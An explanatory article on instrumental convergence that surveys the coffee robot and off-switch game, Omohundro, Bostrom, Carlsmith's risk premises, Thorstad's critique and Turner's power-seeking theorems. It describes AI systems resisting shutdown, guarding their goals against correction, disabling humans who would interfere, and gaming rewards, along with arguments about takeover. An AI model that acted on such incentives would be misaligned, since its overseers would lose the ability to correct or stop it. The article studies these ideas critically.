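# Instrumental convergence in power-seeking agents, and how it can set them against others

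## What the claim says

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful, and will therefore tend to pursue them. The usual examples are staying in existence, holding resources and having influence over others. A charity and a drug cartel have different goals, but both need money and need to keep operating. Most discussion of the hypothesis is about artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers argue that capable AI systems will seek power over people by default, but it applies equally to people, firms and states. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as its most prominent advocates.

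### The robot and the coffee

The standard illustration comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it a fear of death, but if someone switches it off on the way, the coffee does not arrive, so a robot clever enough to work this out has a reason to keep people away from the switch. Russell's short version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*).

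Coffee is the robot's final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something it wants only because it helps to reach another goal. The difference shows when staying on no longer helps the robot get the coffee. If a second robot is ready to finish the errand, the coffee will arrive either way, so the first robot no longer has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

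*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that even a robot that is otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death whenever it would stop the robot from reaching its goal. The paper was responding to the argument, made by some people, that a machine would resist being turned off only if somebody programmed it to value its own survival.

The robot would have the same reason to stay switched on if its goal were to fetch tea, win a chess title or cure malaria. This makes staying switched on a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for a wide range of final goals. Tarsney lists other candidates, including acquiring resources and information, thinking better and keeping one's options open. A less obvious one is protecting the final goal. If an engineer reprograms the robot to fetch tea instead, it will fetch less coffee, so the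 robot with its current goal has a reason to prevent the change.

"A wide range" does not mean "all", and it is easy to build exceptions. Conitzer proposes giving an AI system its own shutdown as its goal, with a promise that its owners will shut it down once it has done a reasonable job at something else. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) finds a formal exception in a class of idealised agents, which avoid death when their rewards are positive numbers and seek it when they are negative. (If running can only lose points, stopping is the best score on offer.)

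The exception that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study is more interesting, because the robot in it still has useful work to do. Its goal is to do what a particular human would value, and it does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch, or turn itself off. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Then:

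- acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average;
- turning itself off is worth 0;
- waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human lets the good action through and stops the bad one.

So the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting without it, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The advantage shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain, and human mistakes can make waiting the worse choice. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. On this account, Russell's coffee robot gains nothing by waiting, because it is certain of its goal.

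### Agents, rewards and policies

Tarsney roughly defines an agent as something that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever ways it believes will best achieve those goals. People fit this definition loosely, and firms and states more loosely still. Tarsney notes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not particularly agentic on their own. They become more agentic when combined with software that carries out the plans they draw up for a user's objective and feeds back the results.

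Formal work needs something more exact than "goal", and usually uses a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome. For the coffee robot, the rule might give 1 to any state with coffee on the desk and 0 to every other state. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation (at the machine, press the button; in the corridor, turn left). An optimal policy does as well by the reward function as any policy could, and reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that adjust a policy to collect more reward. Whether one number can represent a goal is open to doubt. Sutton and Barto answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible" in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.

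In a trained system, what the designer wants, what the reward function rewards and what the resulting policy pursues can differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which the reward function didn't match what the designers wanted. Human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball, but the policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing and earned the reward.

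Ngo and colleagues describe another experiment, in which the reward function was correct. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which took one key, and during training there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters made keys outnumber boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys, even though most of them no longer opened anything. Keys had only instrumental value, but the trained policy behaved as if collecting them were the goal. So even someone who knows a system's reward function exactly may not know its goals. Ngo and colleagues define a policy's goals by its behaviour, as the outcomes it favours if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to them.

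An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. This definition covers a wide range of cases, including the key collector.

### Power as ability

In the literature on instrumental convergence, power mostly means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. This is much broader than the ordinary sense, in which a power-seeker is someone who wants to rule. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a formal measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. As examples, they give money, which helps with many goals, and physical restraint, which hinders most of them. They call an action power-seeking only in comparison with another action the agent could take, when it leads to states where the agent has more of this ability.

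By that definition, a student who learns Spanish is seeking power, and so is a hospital that buys a backup generator, though neither needs to want to dominate anyone. Survival also counts as power in a minimal way, because a dead agent can't bring anything about. Most of the items on Tarsney's list are forms of power in this sense, which is why so much of the debate is about power rather than about each item separately.

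Power over other people is a special case of power, in which the outcomes an agent can bring about include what others do or what happens to them. An argument can shift from power in general to power over people without anyone noticing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that an agent could seek power in the general sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. A person or group is disempowered when they lose the ability to shape what happens to them, and showing that an agent's power-seeking would lead to this requires further premises.

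### Four steps on one river

Those further premises are easier to see if the claim comes apart into four steps.

- **Usefulness:** power helps the agent.
- **Pursuit:** the agent seeks it.
- **Rivalry:** the agent's gain is another's loss.
- **Conflict:** the parties fight or take by force instead of reaching terms.

Two farmers draw water from the same river, one upstream of the other. The river carries 100 units a day and each farm takes 40. The upstream farmer could widen her ditch and take 60. More water would help her with many different goals, such as growing wheat, raising fish or selling the farm at a better price.

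She may still leave the ditch as it is. The digging might take a season's work, she might already have as much land under crops as she cares to manage, or she might not want to be the kind of neighbour who does that. Whether an agent pursues something depends on all its reasons, and usefulness is only one of them. Thorstad makes the same point about himself. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

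Suppose she widens the ditch. When the river carries 100 units a day, she takes 60 and her neighbour still gets his 40. She has sought and gained power, and he has lost nothing. If the river falls to 70 units a day, her 60 leave him 10, where the old ditch would have left him 30. The water is now rivalrous, meaning that one of them can have more only if the other has less.

Even then they need not fight. They could take the water on alternate days, or he could pay her to leave a field fallow. A fight would hurt them both, so both have a reason to settle. They may still fail to settle because of a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. If he pays her in spring, she still controls the gate in August and could still take the water. If he then breaks the gate at night, they have reached open conflict, the last step in the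 chain.

The downstream farmer can lose his crop without a quarrel if he is too weak or too reluctant to start one. Harm to others therefore requires rivalry but not conflict. This matters for AI because one common worry is that one party would be so much stronger than the other that there would be no fight.

Russell's article moves from self-preservation to killing in a single sentence: the coffee robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch "or even" to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Read strictly, this means only that these actions would be useful to the robot. Whether a real system would act on the incentive, and whether violence would serve it better than asking people not to interfere, are separate questions.

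The steps can also hold to different degrees. Most people pursue a salary, far fewer would rob a bank for a larger sum, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad argues that the catastrophic version of the AI argument requires the last kind of pursuit, and that evidence for the milder kinds does not establish it. Uncertainty also compounds across the steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

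### What each kind of evidence can test

Informal arguments like the coffee story mostly support the claim about usefulness. The reader imagines many goals and notices what would help with all of them, which is persuasive for survival but less so for conquest. Turner and colleagues make the case more rigorously. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and in many such environments to avoid shutdown. But "most" here refers to possible reward functions, so the result does not establish which of them a developer will choose, or what goals a system trained on one will end up with. The proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues grant that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources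 at the expense of other agents, and they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

Models with several agents can represent rivalry and conflict. Given the river's flow, each farm's needs and the cost of a broken gate, a model can predict when one farmer's gain starts to hurt the other and when they will fail to reach an agreement. It cannot show whether real rivers and farmers match its assumptions.

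Researchers who study people and states can observe all four steps, with real stakes. But humans may enjoy power and status for their own sake, so a person grabbing power is not clear evidence that power was useful for something else. It is also unclear how much the findings apply to a machine with a different history.

In a staged test, researchers put an AI system in an invented situation, such as learning that its operators are about to shut it down, and record what it does. This is the most direct evidence on pursuit, but it covers one system in one setting, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is elsewhere. It also doesn't establish why the system acted as it did. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a study of a small language model, counts a preference for the answer "KEEP" as avoidance of shutdown, but warns that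 this preference does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. A model that tampers with a shutdown command halfway through a job might be protecting itself, but it might equally be protecting the job, as the coffee robot would, or following a badly worded instruction.

Incidents outside the laboratory cannot be dismissed as artificial, and a single one can show that a behavior is possible. They seldom show why the behavior occurred, because investigators cannot rerun the event with one thing changed. They also do not give a rate, because nobody reports the occasions when an AI agent could have taken more than it needed but did not.

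## The informal argument and the gaps critics find in it

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes explained the search for power as a means to other things. He defined a person's power as their present means to obtain some future good, which is close to how AI researchers use the word. In chapter 11 he attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He put this desire down partly to greed, but he thought that even a man who would be content with moderate power has to acquire more, because otherwise he cannot be sure of keeping what he needs to live well. His example was kings, who have the most power and work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

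In the river example, this would be a farmer who is happy with 40 units a day but widens her ditch anyway, in case her neighbour widens his first. Her reasoning depends on her having a neighbour and wanting to go on living and farming. But proponents of the AI version think the argument holds even for an agent that places no value on its own survival.

### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro, who headed a software company called Self-Aware Systems, set out the best-known early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, the robot would break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off. He compared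 it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

The reasoning is the same as for the coffee robot, applied to more things. Computing power helps the chess robot choose better moves, and money buys chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece on his company's website, adds that if the robot spreads copies of itself over many places, losing any one of them matters less. The original would still usually protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of theirs.

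Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Omohundro also argued that capable systems would become more like the single-minded planner in his example, whatever they were like at first. He described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and Omohundro thought it would end up as an agent that gives every outcome a consistent score and acts to get the highest score it can expect. Bostrom was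 less sure, because an agent that seldom meets anyone out to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. If he is right, agents are under less pressure to become the kind for which the argument works best.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the self-protection argument, while adults in his audiences stood up and screamed at him. Some objections are stronger than that reaction suggests. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a site at Utrecht University, points out that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the possibilities its designers gave it to search. More computing power will let the program look further ahead, but it will never consider guarding its power cable, because that is not a move in chess.

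This objection is correct about ordinary chess programs. But Omohundro was talking about systems that act in the world to achieve their goals, and a robot with arms could guard the cable. So the objection limits the argument to systems that can represent and choose such actions. That excludes chess engines but may include a language model with access to a computer's command line, though being able to take such actions doesn't mean it would.

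### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a more general objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that humans seek dominance because they descend from social primates among whom status helped individuals survive and reproduce. In their view, intelligence helps humans pursue dominance but is not the source of the drive. Machines have a different history, so even a very intelligent one need not want to dominate anyone unless someone builds in that desire.

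Stuart Russell, whose coffee robot LeCun had in mind, replied in a public discussion on Facebook that the robot does not need any such wish. Suppose it gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a chance *p* that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Pressing the button costs *c* points. Then:

- leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *p* on average;
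- pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*.

The robot does best by pressing the button whenever *p* is greater than *c*. In Russell's version, pressing has no downside, so any chance of interference is enough reason to do it. The robot disables the human without hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power.

LeCun's answer was in effect about *c*. He thought designers would have to be extraordinarily foolish to give a powerful machine such a bare objective. He expected them to include terms that penalise harm to people, and to add more when the machine misbehaved, much as education and law do for humans. He also mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years before. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that a competent company had still put that objective into a system that reached billions of people.

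Russell seems clearly right that an agent can have a reason to overpower people without an evolved wish to do so. LeCun's stronger point is that a small penalty can outweigh this reason. If the chance of interference is 1%, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to protect the human. The remaining disagreement is whether designers can attach the right penalty to every harmful action, including those they haven't thought of.

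Omohundro thought this would be hard, and gave an example in an article for the Australian magazine *Issues*. The chess robot discovers that it can get money by robbing people at cash machines. Its designers make it feel revulsion within ten feet of one, so it robs people from just outside that distance. They teach it that stealing is wrong, so it looks for ways of taking money that don't count as stealing. They forbid it to use force, so it hires someone else to do so. Omohundro's remedy was to make the robot care about other people from the start, because it would resist later changes to its values. His position is closer to LeCun's than their tone suggests, since both expected the robot's other values to restrain it. But LeCun expected to be able to correct mistakes as they appeared, whereas Omohundro expected the robot to resist correction.

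### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) separated the claim about means from a claim about ends, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argued that a highly intelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

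One possible objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth doing and then want to do it. David Hume would have denied this, because he held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argued that even if Hume was wrong, and some moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at achieving his aims, such as having all his suffering happen on Tuesdays.

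The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely anyone is to build the sand-counter. Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a narrower version, that if people can build AI systems with human-level intelligence, they can give them an extremely broad range of goals. Bostrom went further and thought simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but it looks weaker for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

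If final goals can vary this much, it seems hard to predict anything about an agent whose goals are unknown. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis was partly an answer to this problem. He claimed that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The table combines his list with Omohundro's and merges Bostrom's separate entries for better thinking and better technology.

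| Proposed subgoal | Why it would help | Who could lose by it | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | People who want to switch it off | A copy or another agent would do the work equally well |
| Goal preservation | A future self with the same goal will keep serving it | Developers who find a mistake in the goal and try to correct it | A change of goal would win other agents' trust |
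| Self-improvement | Better reasoning and tools help with everything that comes later | People who supervise the agent, or whose skills lose their value | Good advice is available, or learning costs more than it brings |
| Resources | Energy, matter, space and time are inputs to almost any project | Anyone who holds or needs the same resources | Getting more costs too much, or others already have it all |

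Bostrom took the exceptions seriously. Agents do not always benefit from keeping their cognitive abilities. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Better technology is not good for everyone either. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but hand-loom weavers had good instrumental reasons to oppose them because their skills would become worthless.

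Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal could have a use for many resources. His example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, then build better instruments and check once more. If each check raises its confidence slightly and has no downside, it never has a reason to stop. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption that checking has no downside. Even a slight preference for saving energy would outweigh the benefit of the hundredth recount, just as a small penalty kept Russell's robot away from the button.

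Bostrom's most dramatic claims are about what he called a singleton, an agent so far ahead that no rival can oppose it. Such an agent could launch one self-copying space probe and eventually hold much of the observable universe with no effort beyond the first launch, so it would have reason to expand even if each extra star was worth very little to it. He was much more careful about agents that face others of similar strength, and said that strategic considerations might qualify his examples in ways nobody yet fully understood. Rivals may give Bostrom's agent a reason to hold back, which is almost the reverse of Hobbes's view that a king seeks more power because he has rivals.

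The harm to other people comes mostly from the agent's pursuit of resources and self-preservation. Omohundro thought a system would have no built-in concern for whom it hurt in getting resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that calculates digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would change its behaviour at once. He took this as a warning against relying on an agent's instrumental reasons to keep it well behaved. It is not a forecast, because the size of the threat depends on how powerful the agent is and how useful people are to it.

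### Does an agent have to keep its goals?

Omohundro and Bostrom both considered goal preservation one of the most firmly supported instrumental goals. Bostrom thought it was in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a software agent might not need any particular copy of itself to survive as long as another copy pursued the same goals. Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books until someone gives it the goal of burning them, after which it works against what it used to want.

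They did allow that an agent might sometimes have reason to change its final goals. It might do better in negotiations if it adopted keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify this, because they could then trust its commitments. It might also deter attacks by coming to value revenge for its own sake. Bostrom noted that people sometimes knowingly change their final goals, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love it.

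*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that the claim is wrong even apart from such exceptions. Suppose the coffee robot swaps its coffee goal for a tea goal at noon. Before noon it does everything its coffee goal requires. After noon it does nothing to get coffee, but it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it currently has. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence argument uses only means-rationality, under which dropping a goal is not a mistake.

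The obvious reply is that at one minute to noon, the robot still wants coffee and knows that an engineer is coming to reprogram it. It expects to fetch 300 cups over the next year if it locks the door, and 20 if it doesn't. If it leaves the door open, it fails to take a means to a goal it has at that moment. This seems a good answer where the robot foresees the change and can act beforehand, and those cases matter most to anyone who wants to correct a faulty system.

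The timing problem still counts against the stronger claim that intelligence by itself keeps goals stable. If a goal fades without the agent having a chance to prevent it, the agent hasn't made an error that better reasoning would have avoided. A very intelligent system's goals might therefore drift, and its developers could not count on good goals lasting any more than bad ones.

### Six premises

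Omohundro and Bostrom described what agents would have reason to do, but did not say how likely a disaster was. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument for such a disaster into six premises and gave each a rough probability. The premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

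1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would bring, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet, than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
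4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

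The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith expected a system with a faulty objective to seek power, rather than simply do its job badly, because power helps with most objectives. He hypothesized that agents which plan well and understand their situation will therefore have incentives by default to gain and keep it. For the same reason, it may be hard to find an objective that makes a system useful without giving it such an incentive. He contrasted this with ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

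The first two premises don't depend on instrumental convergence, so a sceptic about it could accept both and still reach a much lower overall probability. Lowering the third premise from 40% to 10% and the fourth from 65% to 20% would reduce the product from about 5% to about 0.4%. The fifth premise involves rivalry and conflict, since the systems have to gain at people's expense and then win. Whether an attempt would be worth making depends on a system's chances of success, a question Carlsmith took up in later work.

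### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's main complaint is about the word "implying" in Bostrom's thesis. He thinks it joins two separate claims, and that Carlsmith's argument needs a third that is stronger than either:

- *Goal Realization*: there are things that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
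- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization says that power would be useful to an agent, and Goal Pursuit says that the agent would pursue it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first because agents usually have several goals. Robbing a bank would serve many of Thorstad's goals, for example, but he doesn't do it because he also has scruples. He admits that he occasionally bends them, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain. To get from Goal Pursuit to the catastrophic version of the claim, he argues, one has to show that AI systems will care so little about everything else that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

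A defender can answer that this example relies on scruples that are common among humans. Omohundro's robot at the cash machine faces much the same temptation without the scruples, and according to the orthogonality thesis such an agent is possible. Thorstad can accept that and still argue that somebody has to give reasons to expect such agents, and that the usefulness of power is not such a reason.

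Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs. It concerns what a wide range of agents would be likely to do, while Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns *some* deployed systems. If companies deploy a thousand systems and each has an independent 0.1% chance of seeking power on a large scale, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Real systems would not be independent, because many would be copies of one model, and a single power-seeking system would have to prevail against people and the other 999. But a small minority could still be a serious problem. Carlsmith's fifth premise also concerns the aggregate, so humanity could lose control to many systems that each took a little too much power, even if none sought it on a large scale.

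### Would training produce such agents?

Defenders usually fill the gap with what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. They argue that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably pursue certain things to a catastrophic degree. They conclude that a wide range of agents would probably do so.

Thorstad replies that "misaligned" has to mean something different in each premise. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, and it would be no surprise if developers deployed many systems with faults of that size. But a fault that small wouldn't lead a system to disempower humanity. That would take one of two much larger faults. The system might give human disempowerment far too little negative weight, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount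 of it would outweigh the loss, which he calls rapid swamping. For example, a system might count human disempowerment as a loss of a million points but get one point for each billion digits of pi. It would take over if doing so gained it two million blocks of a billion digits, because the points gained would exceed the points lost.

There are two main explanations of how training could lead to faults like these. The first is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. Russell imagined a system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. In one real case, an agent whose score depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. In another, developers wanted a red Lego brick on top of a blue one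 and rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the system turned the red brick upside down instead of stacking it.

The second story is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works during training but fails elsewhere. One example is the agent that kept collecting useless keys. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and then deforested places that had few.

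Thorstad accepts that such things happen and that people may fail to notice them, but he doubts that they will scale up. He argues that the cancer story depends on a machine so poor at understanding instructions that developers have to reduce their wishes to one crude formula, a limitation a superintelligence would be unlikely to have. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and it suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everybody with tumours, it refused on moral grounds. It also explained why collecting keys without opening chests would be a bad way to play. He argues that broader training leaves less room for misgeneralization, and that no known example comes close to the severity the argument requires.

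The GPT-4o replies are good evidence against one version of the worry, because they suggest that a system can understand what people mean by "cure cancer" without being given a list of everything they would object to. The first reply is more useful than the second, because Thorstad's second question nearly supplied the answer. When he asked the first question, he had not yet mentioned tumours, so the model had to come up with the strategies itself.

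The replies are very weak evidence against the version that Bostrom and Carlsmith defend. Under the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's agent can know what people want without caring about it. A system that cared about patients would refuse to infect everyone, but so would one that did not care and wanted its users to trust it. The refusal is therefore not evidence of which kind of system gave it. Thorstad makes nearly the same point when he notes that a system bent on disempowering humanity would hardly announce its plans. GPT-4o was also describing what it would do in an imagined role, with no experiment to run and nothing to gain. In its reply about keys, it could state the scoring rule, whereas the original agent had to work out what mattered from rewards in places where picking up keys and opening chests went together.

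The lack of severe examples is also weaker evidence than it looks. The key collector would have been harmless however strongly it pursued keys, because it lived in a small simulated world. The damage a faulty goal does depends on what the agent can do as well as on the goal, so both sides should have expected weak systems to cause only mild accidents. This doesn't help the defenders much, though, because explaining why there has been no catastrophe doesn't make one more likely.

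Thorstad's best point still holds. Developers choose the training data, watch the results and discard systems that behave badly, so the goals of trained systems are not a random draw from everything the orthogonality thesis permits. Carlsmith concedes that the comparison with people and chimpanzees is limited in a similar way, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of the process that produces AI systems. The two sides disagree about whether that control is good enough, and more reasoning about what would be useful to a hypothetical agent won't settle the question.

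## Theorems on why most goals favour keeping options open

Bostrom claimed that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, but he had no way of measuring the range. To measure it, Turner and colleagues set up a small mathematical world, varied the agent's goal, and counted how many goals favour each action. They wanted to know whether people who worry about power-seeking machines are just crediting them with human instincts, as LeCun and others suspected. In their model, the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the world and not from instincts, because an agent that is still running can reach more outcomes than one that isn't.

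Thorstad disputes what we can infer about the goals of real systems from a count of possible goals, though he does not dispute the proofs themselves. Judging his objection requires knowing exactly what the theorems count.

### A small world with the goal left blank

A Markov decision process is a simple model of an agent making choices over time. It has a list of states the agent can be in, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, based on the current state and the chosen action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. A reward function gives the reward the agent collects in each state it visits.

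Rewards usually count for less the later they come, and the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as one now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 with γ = 0.9, but only 2 with γ = 0.5.

Turner and colleagues fix the states, the actions and the rule for moving between states, but let the reward function vary. In Pac-Man, for example, the maze and the ghosts stay the same, but points could be given for anything, including standing in a corner or being dead. They then ask what the best play looks like across all these scoring rules.

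### POWER and a row of doors

Their measure of power is the value an agent can expect from a state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- *s* is the state in question, and γ is the discount rate.
- *R* is a reward function, and *R(s)* is the reward it gives for being in *s*.
- *V\*(s, γ)* is the total discounted reward that the agent collects from *s* onwards if it follows an optimal policy for *R*.
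- *E[…]* is the average over reward functions, according to how likely one takes each of them to be.

Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total reward into a reward per step. Otherwise, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with *n* doors. Each door opens into a room the agent can never leave, and each room's reward per step is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and the best room's reward is 0.6, the agent enters it and collects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 5.4. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ = 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again. The same happens for any γ, so the corridor's POWER is the reward of the best room, averaged over the draws.

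That average is *n*/(*n* + 1). The *n* random numbers cut the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average, and the highest number is one gap short of 1. So POWER is 1/2 with one door, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

The average gain from each extra door shrinks quickly. The second door adds 1/6, the third adds 1/12, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. An agent that already has plenty of options therefore gains little, on average, from another. An agent whose favourite room happens to be behind the hundredth door would still want that door.

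POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them reward being shut down and nothing else, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy, which sometimes gives silly results. For example, one possible policy is to pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery.

To deal with this, Turner and colleagues also define a version that uses only the policies the agent knows about. Their example has five permanent end states, two of which the agent could find only by extraordinary luck. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that has found the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that knows the whole map has 5/6. So the agent can gain power just by learning, which fits with Omohundro and Bostrom including self-improvement in their lists.

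### What "most" means

Suppose one door leads to shutdown, which is a single permanent state, and another leads to a hallway with two permanent rooms. Each of the three end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the hallway is optimal for 2/3 of the draws if the agent is patient enough not to mind the extra step. With nine rooms, the hallway would be optimal for 9/10.

These fractions depend on the distribution from which the rewards are drawn, and a sceptic could reasonably question that choice. The theorems avoid the need for a distribution by taking a fixed set of rewards, one for each state, and counting the different ways to assign them to the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) does this for a simplified Pac-Man, who is killed by a ghost if he goes left but can finish with either a cherry or an apple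 if he goes right. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

| Reward for death | Reward for cherry | Reward for apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

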